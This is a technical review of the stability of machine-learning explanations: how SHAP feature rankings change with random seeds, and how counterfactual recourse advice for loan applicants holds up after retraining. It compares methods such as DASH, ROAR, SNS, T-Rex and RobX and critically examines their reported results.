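In a neural network, the seed sets the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which units dropout randomly switches off at each training step. In a tree model, it may set which rows and features each tree can use. These choices matter most when features can substitute for each other. If income and deposits rise and fall together, a model can rely on either one, or on a mixture, and lose little accuracy.

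In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, three independent researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads) describe how this happens in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose the rows drawn for the first tree make income look slightly more useful than deposits. The tree splits on income, which also removes much of the error that a split on deposits would have removed. If ρ is the correlation between the two features, only a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in deposits is independent of income, so later trees have less reason to use deposits. The estimated number of splits over T trees is

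income: T/(2 − ρ²), deposits: (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²)

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, about 84 splits are on income and 16 on deposits. With another seed, more of the early splits might be on deposits, and the numbers could reverse.

The formula overestimates the effect. It predicts a ratio of 5.3 at this correlation, but in simulations the ratio was about 2.0 with single-split trees and 1.3 with trees three levels deep. One split uses only part of the information in a feature, so using one feature first leaves more for the other to contribute than the formula assumes.

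Random forests train their trees separately, so a feature used in one tree gains no advantage in the others, and interchangeable features end up with nearly equal importance if there are enough trees. The Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero, is the opposite extreme because it can keep one correlated feature and drop the rest. But a Lasso with a small penalty will keep two weakly correlated features if both help to predict the outcome, so Caraker and colleagues go too far in claiming that it keeps exactly one feature from every correlated group, however weak the correlation.

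In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) compared the layers of neural networks they had trained on handwritten digits with different random seeds. The final layers were very similar, which fits the networks' similar accuracy, but the middle layers were quite different. Watson and colleagues suggest that the networks' explanations differ because explanations take the whole model into account.

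Differences in layers can't fully explain why two networks get different SHAP scores, because SHAP uses only a model's outputs. If two networks had different layers but computed exactly the same function, their SHAP scores would be identical. The networks must therefore give different outputs for some of the altered inputs that SHAP uses, such as a digit with half its pixels replaced. This can happen even when they agree on every real digit.

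### Telling two runs apart

Watson and colleagues measure seed stability by training a second model, a logistic regression, to look at an explanation and guess which of two networks it came from. If its accuracy for networks a and b is M(a, b), the consistency of a group of networks is

C = 1 − average of 2|M(a, b) − 0.5|

Guessing at random gives an accuracy of 0.5 and a consistency of 1. If the classifier is always right, consistency is 0.

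They repeatedly trained several kinds of model, changing the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. The accuracy of each kind barely changed between runs, but the consistency of its SHAP explanations was often close to zero:

| Model | Data | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | handwritten digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten residual networks | handwritten digits | 99.1% | 0.22 |
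| Convolutional network | handwritten digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Three DenseNet-121 models voting | chest X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

The support vector machine is so consistent because its training problem has a single best solution, which means that changing the seed or the order of the data barely changes the trained model. Other equally accurate models may exist, but this training procedure never produces them. A bank that switched to such a method would get reproducible explanations, but it would have no more reason to prefer its model to the alternatives.

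Consistency can be 0 even when the explanations differ too little for a doctor to notice. Suppose the second network's explanations match the first's, except that one pixel in the corner always scores 0.001 higher. The classifier could learn to use that pixel to tell the networks apart every time, although a doctor would see the same saliency map. On the X-rays, at least, the differences weren't all of this kind. Watson and colleagues show three examples in which SHAP scores changed in the lungs and heart as well as the background.

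The measure can also miss large differences, because the classifier doesn't compare the two networks' explanations of the same image. If one network relies on the left lung for half the patients and the right lung for the rest, and another network does the reverse, every patient's explanation differs between the networks. But the two collections of explanations look alike, so the classifier does no better than chance and consistency is 1.

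Some of the measured difference might come from the explainer. Watson and colleagues argue that it comes from the models, since consistency is only weakly correlated with infidelity (0.4) and max-sensitivity (−0.3). A more direct test is to run the explainer repeatedly on one network. Caraker and colleagues did this with medical records that have 30 features, which form 435 pairs. When they explained one network 20 times with different samples of 50 background rows, 11% of the pairs changed order often enough to count as unstable. With 200 background rows, 4% did. When they explained 20 networks trained from different seeds, 87% of the pairs were unstable. The explainer's noise therefore accounts for little of the change, at least for these small networks.

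### Words in a text

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, take more care than most to compare equally accurate models. They trained 200 versions of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate, after checking that the best and worst of these didn't differ significantly in accuracy. This check is fairly loose, because with 1,000 test texts and accuracies of around 90%, two models could be almost two percentage points apart and still pass.

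They then used only texts that all 100 models put in the same class, so they never compared explanations of opposite predictions.

The explainer gives each word a relevance score. One way to summarise 100 sets of scores is a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance between words of their average scores, and the noise is the variance of each word's score between models, averaged over the words. The example below shows why Bogaert and colleagues prefer a different measure:

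| | this | reform | looks | absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, model A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| First pair, model B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second pair, model A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second pair, model B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both pairs of models have the same average scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), and each word's score varies by the same amount, so their signal-to-noise ratios are equal. But the models in the first pair rank the words in the same order, while those in the second disagree about which word matters most. Correlating each model's scores with the averages shows this difference, giving 1 for both models in the first pair and 0.60 and 0.87 for those in the second. Correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in the scores, so Bogaert and colleagues also recommend plotting how much each word's score varies.

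The experiment compared two ways of training. In "frozen" models, only the final classification layers were trained on the news data, while in "fine-tuned" models all the weights were. The frozen models had more stable explanations. For one 51-word text, the top-seven lists from all 100 frozen models contained only 10 different words in total, whereas the lists from the fine-tuned models contained most of the words in the text. But the frozen models share most of their weights, so changing the seed affected only a small part of each model. The experiment doesn't show how much the explanations would vary if the shared part had also been trained from different seeds.

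Caraker and colleagues report a smaller test on DistilBERT, in which they scored words by how much attention the model gave them. They fine-tuned the model from five seeds and counted 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs as unstable. The pair "not" and "bad" had a flip rate of 40%, but this part of the preprint seems to count the share of model pairs that disagree, so one model that differs from the other four is enough to produce that rate.

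### Details and broad groups

Explanations may agree on a broad group of features but disagree about the details. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. He trained each of six designs four times, with different seeds, and used gradients to find the customer that most influenced each choice.

Two versions of the same design agreed on the most influential customer 50% to 52% of the time. They agreed on the most influential family of features, such as vehicle capacity or delivery times, 63% to 99% of the time, depending on the design. Afifi's explanation for the gap is that many customers have similar scores, so a small change can reorder them.

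These percentages are hard to compare because agreement by chance is much more likely for families. Two random choices among 50 customers agree 2% of the time, so 50% is well above chance. There are only four families, and one may dominate almost every decision. In the designs with the highest agreement, capacity and demand received about 60% of the total score on average. An explainer that output "capacity" at every stop would agree perfectly between seeds.

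The family was least stable, at about 63%, in two designs that could break constraints during training in exchange for a penalty. Afifi points out that these designs spread their decisions over more features, which makes it less clear which family comes first. Some of the disagreement about customers may also arise simply because two planners that choose different early stops have their vans in different places later. Their later explanations then concern different decisions, unless the test forces both planners along the same route.

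### The impossibility result

The central claim of *The Attribution Impossibility* is that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Each feature j has an importance score φⱼ(f) in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP score. The three properties are:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
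- It is complete if, for any two features, it puts one above the other. Ties are not allowed.

The proof also assumes what the preprint calls the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives the first a higher score and another model gives the second a higher score. With income and deposits as the two features, it runs as follows:

1. By assumption, model A scores income higher and model B scores deposits higher.
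2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is income.
3. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so income also comes first for model B.
4. But a ranking that is faithful to model B must put deposits first, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts deposits first instead, the same contradiction arises with model A.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion nearly follows from the definitions alone. A single ranking can match the order in every model only if all the models have the same order. None of the four steps depends on SHAP, and correlation serves only as a reason to believe the assumption. Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple, and see their contribution as finding the right assumption and working out which compromises remain possible.

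The definition of "stable" here is also strict. It requires identical rankings, whereas seed stability, as most researchers measure it, requires only similar explanations. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning than usual, because a ranking counts as faithful if it matches the scores, even when the scores misrepresent what the model computes. The contradiction disappears if ties are allowed. The bank can then tell the applicant that her income and deposits together were the main reason for the refusal, and this could be true of both models.

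Whether the result matters in practice therefore depends on how often equally good models rank features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues support the assumption with an argument from symmetry. If swapping income and deposits in every row would leave the overall distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping the roles of the two features in any model produces an equally accurate model with their importance scores exchanged. If the training procedure also has no built-in preference for either feature, both orders are equally likely.

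Real features are rarely interchangeable in this sense, even when their correlation is high. The preprint's own experiments show how much this matters:

| Pair of features | Data | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area of cell nuclei | breast cancer | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | breast cancer | 0.82 | 2% |
| Income and debt-to-income ratio | synthetic loans | 0.99 | 8% |
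| Income and credit score | synthetic loans | 0.98 | 0% |

On real loan data from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs of features was unstable. The borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so their ranking was stable. Caraker and colleagues conclude that rankings are unstable only when features are similarly important as well as correlated. This is more accurate than the claim in their abstract that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip".

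They also checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Lean can't check whether a bank's models satisfy those assumptions. The short proof assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. The results on boosted trees also assume, among other things, that a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits. In 50 models of the breast-cancer data, the ratio between the two varied by 35% to 66% of its average, depending on the depth of the trees.

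### How often rankings flip

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 XGBoost models from different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they calculated a flip rate, the share of models that ranked the two features in the less common order. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

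A dataset counts toward the survey's 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, and datasets with more features are more likely to have one. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. The unstable pair may also be two features that hardly matter. In the freight study from the previous section, most of the instability in tree ensembles was among unimportant features. The survey therefore doesn't show that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, although the preprint's introduction describes it that way.

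Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models often fails to reveal an unstable pair. In their detailed table, the chance of detecting such a pair is 32% if its true flip rate is 10%, the threshold, and 60% if it is 15%. In some places they give about 60% for the 10% threshold, which is inconsistent with the table.

Errors can also occur in the other direction. By the same table, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of looking unstable. If a dataset had 20 independent pairs like that, at least one would look unstable about 79% of the time. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

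Seed instability also depends on the training settings. Each tree in the survey used a random 80% of the rows and 80% of the features. When Caraker and colleagues used all the rows and features, XGBoost became deterministic, and all 50 models had identical rankings. They call 80% of the rows the default, but XGBoost uses all the rows and features by default. A bank that keeps the defaults will therefore see no seed instability, although other equally accurate models still exist and new data could easily lead to one of them.

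Some of the measured instability can come from the experimental design. In the main breast-cancer experiment, 162 of the 435 feature pairs (37%) were unstable across 50 models. But each seed also changed the split into training and test data, so SHAP explained the models on different patients. In a separate control, Caraker and colleagues kept both sets fixed and varied only the seed, and the number fell to 102 pairs (23%). They conclude that randomness in the models accounts for about 63% of the instability, and the changing test sets for the rest.

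The second part of this conclusion doesn't follow. A new split also changes the training rows, so some of the difference could be instability under changed data. Only the 23% measures seed stability, and it may be too high. The control's maximum flip rate is 0.51, but the share of models in the minority can't exceed 0.5. The flip rate may instead be the share of model pairs that disagree, which is 51% when 50 models split evenly. By that measure, three models out of 50 disagreeing with the rest are enough to exceed 10%, while the survey's definition would require six.

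A simulation of 10,000 loan applications shows how the choice of model can affect the explanation an individual applicant receives. Five of the eight features were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the bank used. Most often, the main reason changed between salary and bonus. An applicant might not mind that change much, since both are income, but she would need to know whether asking for a higher salary could help her under the model in use.

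### Averaging over many models

One response is to train many models and average their scores:

φ̄ⱼ = (φⱼ(f₁) + … + φⱼ(f_M))/M

where M is the number of models. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH. It averages only the explanations, so the bank keeps its existing model and uses the others solely to explain it.

Averaging helps because much of the variation between seeds cancels out. Let Δ be the average gap between the scores of two features, and σ the standard deviation of that gap between models. If the gaps are normally distributed, the probability that an average over M models puts the features in the wrong order is

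Φ(−Δ√M/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Suppose the gap is half its standard deviation. A single model then gets the order wrong 31% of the time, and an average over 25 models gets it wrong 0.6% of the time. To bring the error down to 5%, the bank needs about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, which is 11 in this case.

In a test on synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate for correlated pairs from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. Explaining one model repeatedly on resampled data didn't help, because this reduces only the explainer's noise. Close pairs need many more models. For the worst pair in the breast-cancer data, the results were:

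| Models in the average | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The final flip rate of zero is misleading because Caraker and colleagues trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 uses the same models and must give the same answer. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to bring the flip rate for this pair down to 5%.

If two features are truly interchangeable, no number of models will settle their order. The gap between the averages shrinks, but each feature still has an even chance of coming out slightly ahead. The preprint's proof that averaging produces ties assumes that each feature takes the early lead in exactly the same number of models, which random seeds won't guarantee. In practice the bank needs a rule for declaring a tie. The preprint suggests dividing the average gap by its standard error,

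Z = |average gap| / (σ/√M)

and declaring a tie if Z is below 1.96.

This rule is reasonable for the average, but Caraker and colleagues also treat a pair with a higher Z as stable in single models. It may not be, because training more models makes the average more certain without reducing the variation between single models. With 25 models, for example, their formula gives a Z of 1.96 when the gap is only 0.39 standard deviations, and about 35% of single models would then reverse the order.

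Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. In the synthetic test, a method that ranked two features only when their confidence intervals didn't overlap had flip rates of at most 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. Laberge and colleagues (2023), cited by Caraker and colleagues, found that the rankings shared by a set of good models often give only a partial order. An applicant would then learn that income mattered more than account age under all the models, but not whether it mattered more than deposits.

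The main objection to averaging explanations across models is that the average may not describe the model that made the decision. Suppose 13 of 25 models rely on income and ignore deposits, and the other 12 do the opposite. The averaged explanation gives both features about equal weight, although no model does. If the bank uses one of the 13, an applicant who increases her deposits because of this explanation does not improve her chances.

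Correlating each model's explanation with the average, as Bogaert and colleagues did, can show how serious this problem is. In their experiments, the correlation varied widely between seeds, so the average described some models much better than others.

*The Attribution Impossibility* distinguishes explaining one model from explaining what models of that kind tend to learn, and proposes averaging across models for the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, it recommends reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability. But it recommends the averaged ranking for telling applicants why a lender refused them. That is hard to justify, since one particular model refused them, and that model's own scores with the same warning would suit them better.

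The bank can avoid the objection by also averaging the 25 models' predictions and basing its decisions on the average. SHAP scores are additive, so the average of the models' signed scores is exactly the SHAP explanation of their average output, as long as all the scores are computed with the same background data. This doesn't hold for the absolute scores that DASH averages. The explanation would then describe the model in use and change less with new seeds, but the bank would have to run 25 models for every application.

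Small ensembles may not be enough to make explanations consistent. The three-network ensemble that Watson and colleagues trained on X-rays was almost no more consistent than a single network. Averaging three independent models reduces the standard deviation of their scores only by a factor of about 1.7, and a classifier that can use any recognisable difference can still distinguish two such ensembles.

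## Counterfactual explanations after a model update

A feature attribution describes a decision, but a counterfactual explanation also works as advice. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her at a higher income may spend a year reaching it, and by then the bank may have a new model. The stability of attributions under retraining depends on how similar the old and new explanations are. For a counterfactual, it matters more whether the bank approves her after she follows the advice.

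A counterfactual is valid for a model if the model gives it the favourable decision. Validity after retraining is the share of old counterfactuals that are still valid for the new model. Researchers call advice on how to reverse a decision "recourse", so they also write about "robust recourse".

Suppose the bank approves everyone who earns at least $50,000, and refuses an applicant who earns $45,000. One explainer gives her a target of $51,000, and another gives her a target of $55,000. The bank then retrains its model, and the threshold rises to $53,000.

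| Advice | Extra income needed | Threshold at $50,000 | Threshold at $53,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach $51,000 | $6,000 | approved | refused |
| Reach $55,000 | $10,000 | approved | approved |

The more demanding advice remains valid after the update, but it requires her to earn another $4,000, which she won't need for approval if the threshold stays the same.

The similarity of explanations before and after retraining is a poor guide to whether the original advice still works. Suppose the first explainer always recommends $1,000 more than the threshold. If retraining raises the threshold from $50,000 to $53,000, the recommendation rises from $51,000 to $54,000, but an applicant who reached $55,000 on the second explainer's advice is still approved. If the threshold rises only to $51,200, the recommendation rises by $1,200, but an applicant who followed the original advice and reached $51,000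 is refused.

*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) defines robustness as the expected similarity between the counterfactuals before and after a change to the input or model. An auditor can use this measure to check whether a bank's explanations are consistent, but it doesn't show whether an applicant who makes the suggested changes will be approved.

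### Four meanings of robustness

The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante et al., 2024) distinguishes four robustness requirements. Here, f(x) = 1 if the model approves applicant x and 0 if it refuses, and x′ = c(x; f) is the counterfactual that the explainer gives to a refused applicant.

| What varies | Condition |
|---|---|
| The person's data | ‖c(x₁; f) − c(x₂; f)‖ ≤ k‖x₁ − x₂‖ for similar refused applicants x₁ and x₂ |
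| How exactly she follows the advice | f(x′ + e) = 1 for every small error e |
| The model, through retraining | f₂(x′) = 1 for every new model f₂ close enough to f |
| The choice among equally good models | fᵢ(x′) = 1 for every model fᵢ in a chosen set |

Only the first condition compares two explanations, so it is a form of input stability. The other three concern a model's decision on a single counterfactual. The survey covers 35 methods, 18 of which address retraining.

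The first condition can be impossible to meet with a single counterfactual. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income or savings of at least $50,000. For an applicant with an income of $45,000 and savings of $44,900, the smallest change that leads to approval is a higher income. For an applicant with those two figures swapped, it is higher savings. Their counterfactuals are about $7,200 apart, although the applicants themselves are only about $140 apart. Jiang and colleagues describe a proposal by Leofante and Potyka to give each applicant a set of varied counterfactuals. In this example, each applicant would receive both options, so the two sets would be nearly identical.

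Imperfect execution matters because nobody controls their income to the dollar. If the applicant misses her target by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1,000, aiming for $51,000 leaves her below the old threshold 16% of the time, and aiming for $55,000 almost never does. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) lets the applicant choose an acceptable failure rate. It reports that two methods that guard against the worst case recommended changes up to ten times as large as its own method did.

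In the threshold example, a $3,000 rise in the threshold has the same effect as missing the target by $3,000. With several features, a model change and an error in following the advice can have different effects, even when they are the same size. If a linear model approves when w·x ≥ b, an error of size r in reaching the counterfactual x′ can lower the score by up to r‖w‖, while a change of size r in the weights can lower it by up to r‖x′‖. A counterfactual may therefore have enough margin to stay approved after one but not the other.

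The fourth demand resembles the third, but it assumes no change in the data, and the alternative models can have any architecture. Model multiplicity also raises a problem that retraining doesn't, because some of the models may approve the applicant while others refuse. Some methods therefore choose the decision and the counterfactual together, by looking for a group of models that give the applicant the same decision and whose counterfactuals are valid for every model in the group.

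### Planning for the worst model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed what they believed was the first method for finding recourse that survives model changes. Their method, ROAR, solves

min over x″ of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λc(x, x″) ]

Here w is the model's weights, Δ is the set of changes δ that the bank considers plausible, ℓ is a loss that grows as the model moves away from approving x″, and c is the cost of getting from x to x″. A larger λ makes cost matter more. The program starts from the applicant's data, then repeatedly finds the change in weights that most weakens the current advice and adjusts the advice to do better against that changed model.

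If the threshold in the example could plausibly move by up to $3,000, the worst case is a threshold of $53,000, and the least demanding safe advice is to reach exactly that amount. The advice would fail if the threshold moved to $54,000. For a neural network, ROAR accounts for changes to LIME's linear approximation of the network rather than to the network itself.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested three real data shifts: corrections to a German credit dataset, later years of small-business loans in California, and students from a different Portuguese school. They compared ROAR with a standard search for a nearby counterfactual. Cost is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, so costs can be compared only within a row.

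| Model and shift | Standard search: cost | Valid after shift | ROAR: cost | Valid after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, corrected data | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Logistic regression, later years | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Logistic regression, other school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| Neural network, corrected data | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Neural network, later years | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
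| Neural network, other school | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

"Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse" says that ROAR achieves this without substantially increasing the cost, but on the corrected credit data the cost roughly tripled. In the second row, ROAR has a lower cost than the standard search only because the standard search missed the lowest-cost option. For the same model, a method based on integer programming found advice with a cost of 1.50, and 16% of that advice survived the update.

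The shift only partly explains the 72% in the fourth row. Only 78% of ROAR's advice for that network worked on the original model, probably because the linear approximation was poor.

Upadhyay and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much more an applicant must change to follow robust advice than ordinary advice, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring. One of its terms is D√(ln(1/η)/2), where D is the largest distance between any two possible applicants and 1 − η is the probability that the bound holds. When that probability is above about 87%, this term alone is larger than D.

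### Looking for steady ground

In the threshold example, advice to raise income by more is always safer. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) show in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that this isn't true of deep networks, which can have several decision boundaries. For example, a network might approve incomes from $50,000 to $58,000, refuse those from $58,000 to $62,000 because of a few odd cases in the training data, and approve everything higher. Reaching $57,000 takes a larger increase than reaching $54,000, but leaves the applicant only $1,000 from a boundary instead of $4,000.

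The experiments used five ways of generating counterfactuals and 100 retrained networks for each kind of change. In a linear regression, a counterfactual's distance from the original input explained at most 17% of the variation in how often it failed, and 6% or less on five of the six datasets. The counterfactuals that stayed valid tended to be farther from the input than the minimum, so extra distance seems necessary but not sufficient.

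Black and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should have a high score in a region where the score changes slowly, i.e. where the model has a small local Lipschitz constant. They prove a bound on how much the gradients near a counterfactual can change when only the network's last layer changes. They use this bound mainly to motivate a search, and it doesn't directly limit how often counterfactuals fail.

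Measuring the Lipschitz constant during the search is expensive, so they replace it with something simpler. Their Stable Neighbor Search (SNS) starts from an existing counterfactual x′ and looks within a set distance of it for the point x″ that maximises

∫₀¹ s(t·x″) dt

where s is the model's score between 0 and 1. This is the average score along a straight line from the all-zero input to x″, which the program estimates from ten points. The line is a strange choice of neighbourhood, since most of it may be far from x″, but the method works well in their tests. These results are for counterfactuals that minimise Euclidean distance, after retraining with a new random seed:

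| Dataset | Failures before SNS | Failures after SNS | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 61% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| German credit | 56% | 6% | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 4% | 2.65 | 4.68 |
| Seizure | 77% | 13% | 8.23 | 9.60 |

The price of stability varies a lot. It is about 17% on the seizure data, but on HELOC the cost rises fifteenfold.

Like a new seed, a small change to the training data can invalidate counterfactuals that require only small changes to the input. Removing a single row from the HELOC training data, with the starting weights unchanged, invalidated 55% of the original counterfactuals.

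If a boundary is equally likely to move either way, advice right on it should fail about half the time. The failure rates before SNS are all higher, probably because a search for the nearest approved point tends to find places where the old model happens to approve unusually weak applications, and there is no reason to expect a new model to do so in the same places.

### Guarantees with probabilities

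ROAR considers only changes that move the parameters a limited distance. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object that a network's parameters can change drastically while its decisions hardly change. They instead define a "naturally-occurring" change by its effect on the scores. They treat the new model M as random, with an average score for every input equal to the old model's score m(x). On realistic inputs, M's score varies little around that average. M's Lipschitz constant is at most γ.

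To test a counterfactual x, they draw k random points xᵢ around it from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and compute its stability:

R(x) = (1/k) Σ [m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖]

The first term rewards a high score throughout the neighbourhood, and the second allows for how much a new model's score could differ between x and the points around it. The guarantee is

Pr(M(x) ≥ R(x) − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γₘ)²σ²))

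where γₘ is the old model's Lipschitz constant and ε is a safety margin. If R(x) − ε is at least 0.5, the new model will probably approve the applicant.

The theorem's result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the new model's average score around x stays close to the old model's average there. Given that assumption, the main remaining uncertainty comes from the random draw of the k points, which is why drawing more of them raises the probability.

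The assumption that new models agree with the old one on average also rules out drift in one direction. Suppose the bank's threshold moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of $2,000. If the average move is zero, advice to reach $51,000 still works 69% of the time, and advice to reach $55,000 works 99% of the time. If a recession raises the threshold by $3,000 on average, these figures fall to 16% and 84%.

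The test is also very hard to pass when there are many features. HELOC has 23, and with the recommended σ of 0.1 the random points lie about 0.47 from x on average. If γ is 1, the average score around x must be at least 0.97 for R(x) to reach 0.5, and if γ is 1.1, no counterfactual can pass.

In practice nobody knows γ, so Hamman and colleagues replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|, the variation in the old model's own score. The proof doesn't cover this version, which is the one they test. Their program T-Rex:I starts from any counterfactual and moves it uphill until its stability passes a threshold. A second program, T-Rex:NN, picks the nearest real data point that passes. On HELOC, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and 50 networks trained from new seeds, the results were:

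| Method | Cost | Valid after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest counterfactual | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| T-Rex:I | 1.02 | 98.2% |
| SNS | 1.20 | 98.0% |
| ROAR | 1.69 | 92.6% |
| Nearest approved data point | 1.91 | 51.1% |
| T-Rex:NN | 2.50 | 84.0% |

A cost of 1.02 is slightly more than the cost of moving one feature across its whole range, which is a lot to ask of an applicant. Hamman and colleagues chose the stability threshold to get high validity, so a bank that has to set the threshold before it knows its future models may get somewhat lower validity than 98.2%.

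Mishra and colleagues expected counterfactuals that resemble real data to survive retraining better. The fifth row only partly supports this, because its counterfactuals are real data points and nearly half of them lost their approval after retraining. Counterfactuals that are robust to retraining can also be unrealistic. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, an outlier test flagged essentially all the SNS counterfactuals as anomalous.

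### Benchmarks and methods since 2025

Recent methods mostly extend these ideas. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) seeks optimal solutions to ROAR's formulation. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a bound that guarantees validity for a given size of model change, and also favours realistic counterfactuals. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator once, then lets the user set one number, the minimum average probability of approval across an ensemble of models.

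Comparing such methods was difficult for years because most papers tested at most two robust alternatives. *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) put nine robust methods into one software library. In *CEL*, Furman et al. (2026) consider the library's scope narrow and say that the field still lacked a fully controlled benchmark.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, offer the most direct comparison so far. They trained five small networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals with six robust methods and two ordinary ones. They then tested each counterfactual on 200 changed models, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. They had not used any of these changed models to generate or tune the counterfactuals.

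Four of the robust methods are new to this account:

- APΔS tries random small changes to the network's parameters and requires the advice to survive almost all of them.
- RNCE certifies advice against every parameter change within a small interval.
- BetaRCE tests advice on 32 networks trained on resampled data.
- RobX scores stability much as Hamman and colleagues do, and moves weak advice towards a stable training example.

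The table shows some of the results, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to that feature's typical spread.

| Method | Distance, HELOC | Still valid, HELOC | Still valid, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 0.435 | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| APΔS | 0.363 | 94.7% | 58.5% |
| ROAR with LIME | 0.477 | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Nearest approved example | 0.858 | 83.1% | 94.8% |
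| BetaRCE | 0.920 | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| RNCE | 0.948 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 0.959 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| RobX, strict threshold | 1.367 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On HELOC, APΔS suggests smaller changes than the standard search, and its suggestions are much more robust, so keeping changes small doesn't always conflict with robustness. Larger changes can also add little benefit. On HELOC, the strict version of RobX requires 43% more change than the moderate version, whose suggestions already remain valid almost every time.

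The averages combine very different results for different kinds of model change. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid after small parameter changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a new seed. Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of the networks' test predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for new seeds and 4.9% for training on resampled data. Changing about 5% of predictions can invalidate most counterfactuals because those that change the input only slightly lie near the decision boundary, where the models' predictions differ.

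APΔS could in principle guard against larger changes to a model. Kostrzewa and Zięba had set its limit on parameter change using small updates, which moved no parameter in the breast-cancer networks by more than about 0.008. When they measured the limit on networks trained from new starting weights, it rose to between 0.62 and 0.71, and in a small test APΔS found no counterfactuals. A guarantee based on parameter distance therefore cannot usefully cover networks retrained from new starting weights.

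The validity scores cover just the counterfactuals that worked on the original model. On a dataset of wines, only 72.8% of ROAR's counterfactuals did, and 93.1% of those still worked after the update. ROAR therefore gave advice that worked before and after the update for 67.8% of requests, a smaller share than using the nearest approved example did.

None of the eight kinds of change involves a shift in the population, such as one caused by a recession. The added training rows come from the same dataset as the old ones, and the changed labels are random. RobX's near-perfect scores therefore apply to a bank that retrains under stable conditions. The 2021 tests of ROAR used real shifts, and in one of them a third of ROAR's advice failed.

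It is also unclear how much extra effort applicants would accept for safer advice. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments in the studies they surveyed. The distances in these benchmarks treat changes in different features as interchangeable, but an applicant might find it easy to wait two years for a longer credit history and impossible to raise her income by $10,000.

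## Stability of features found inside neural networks

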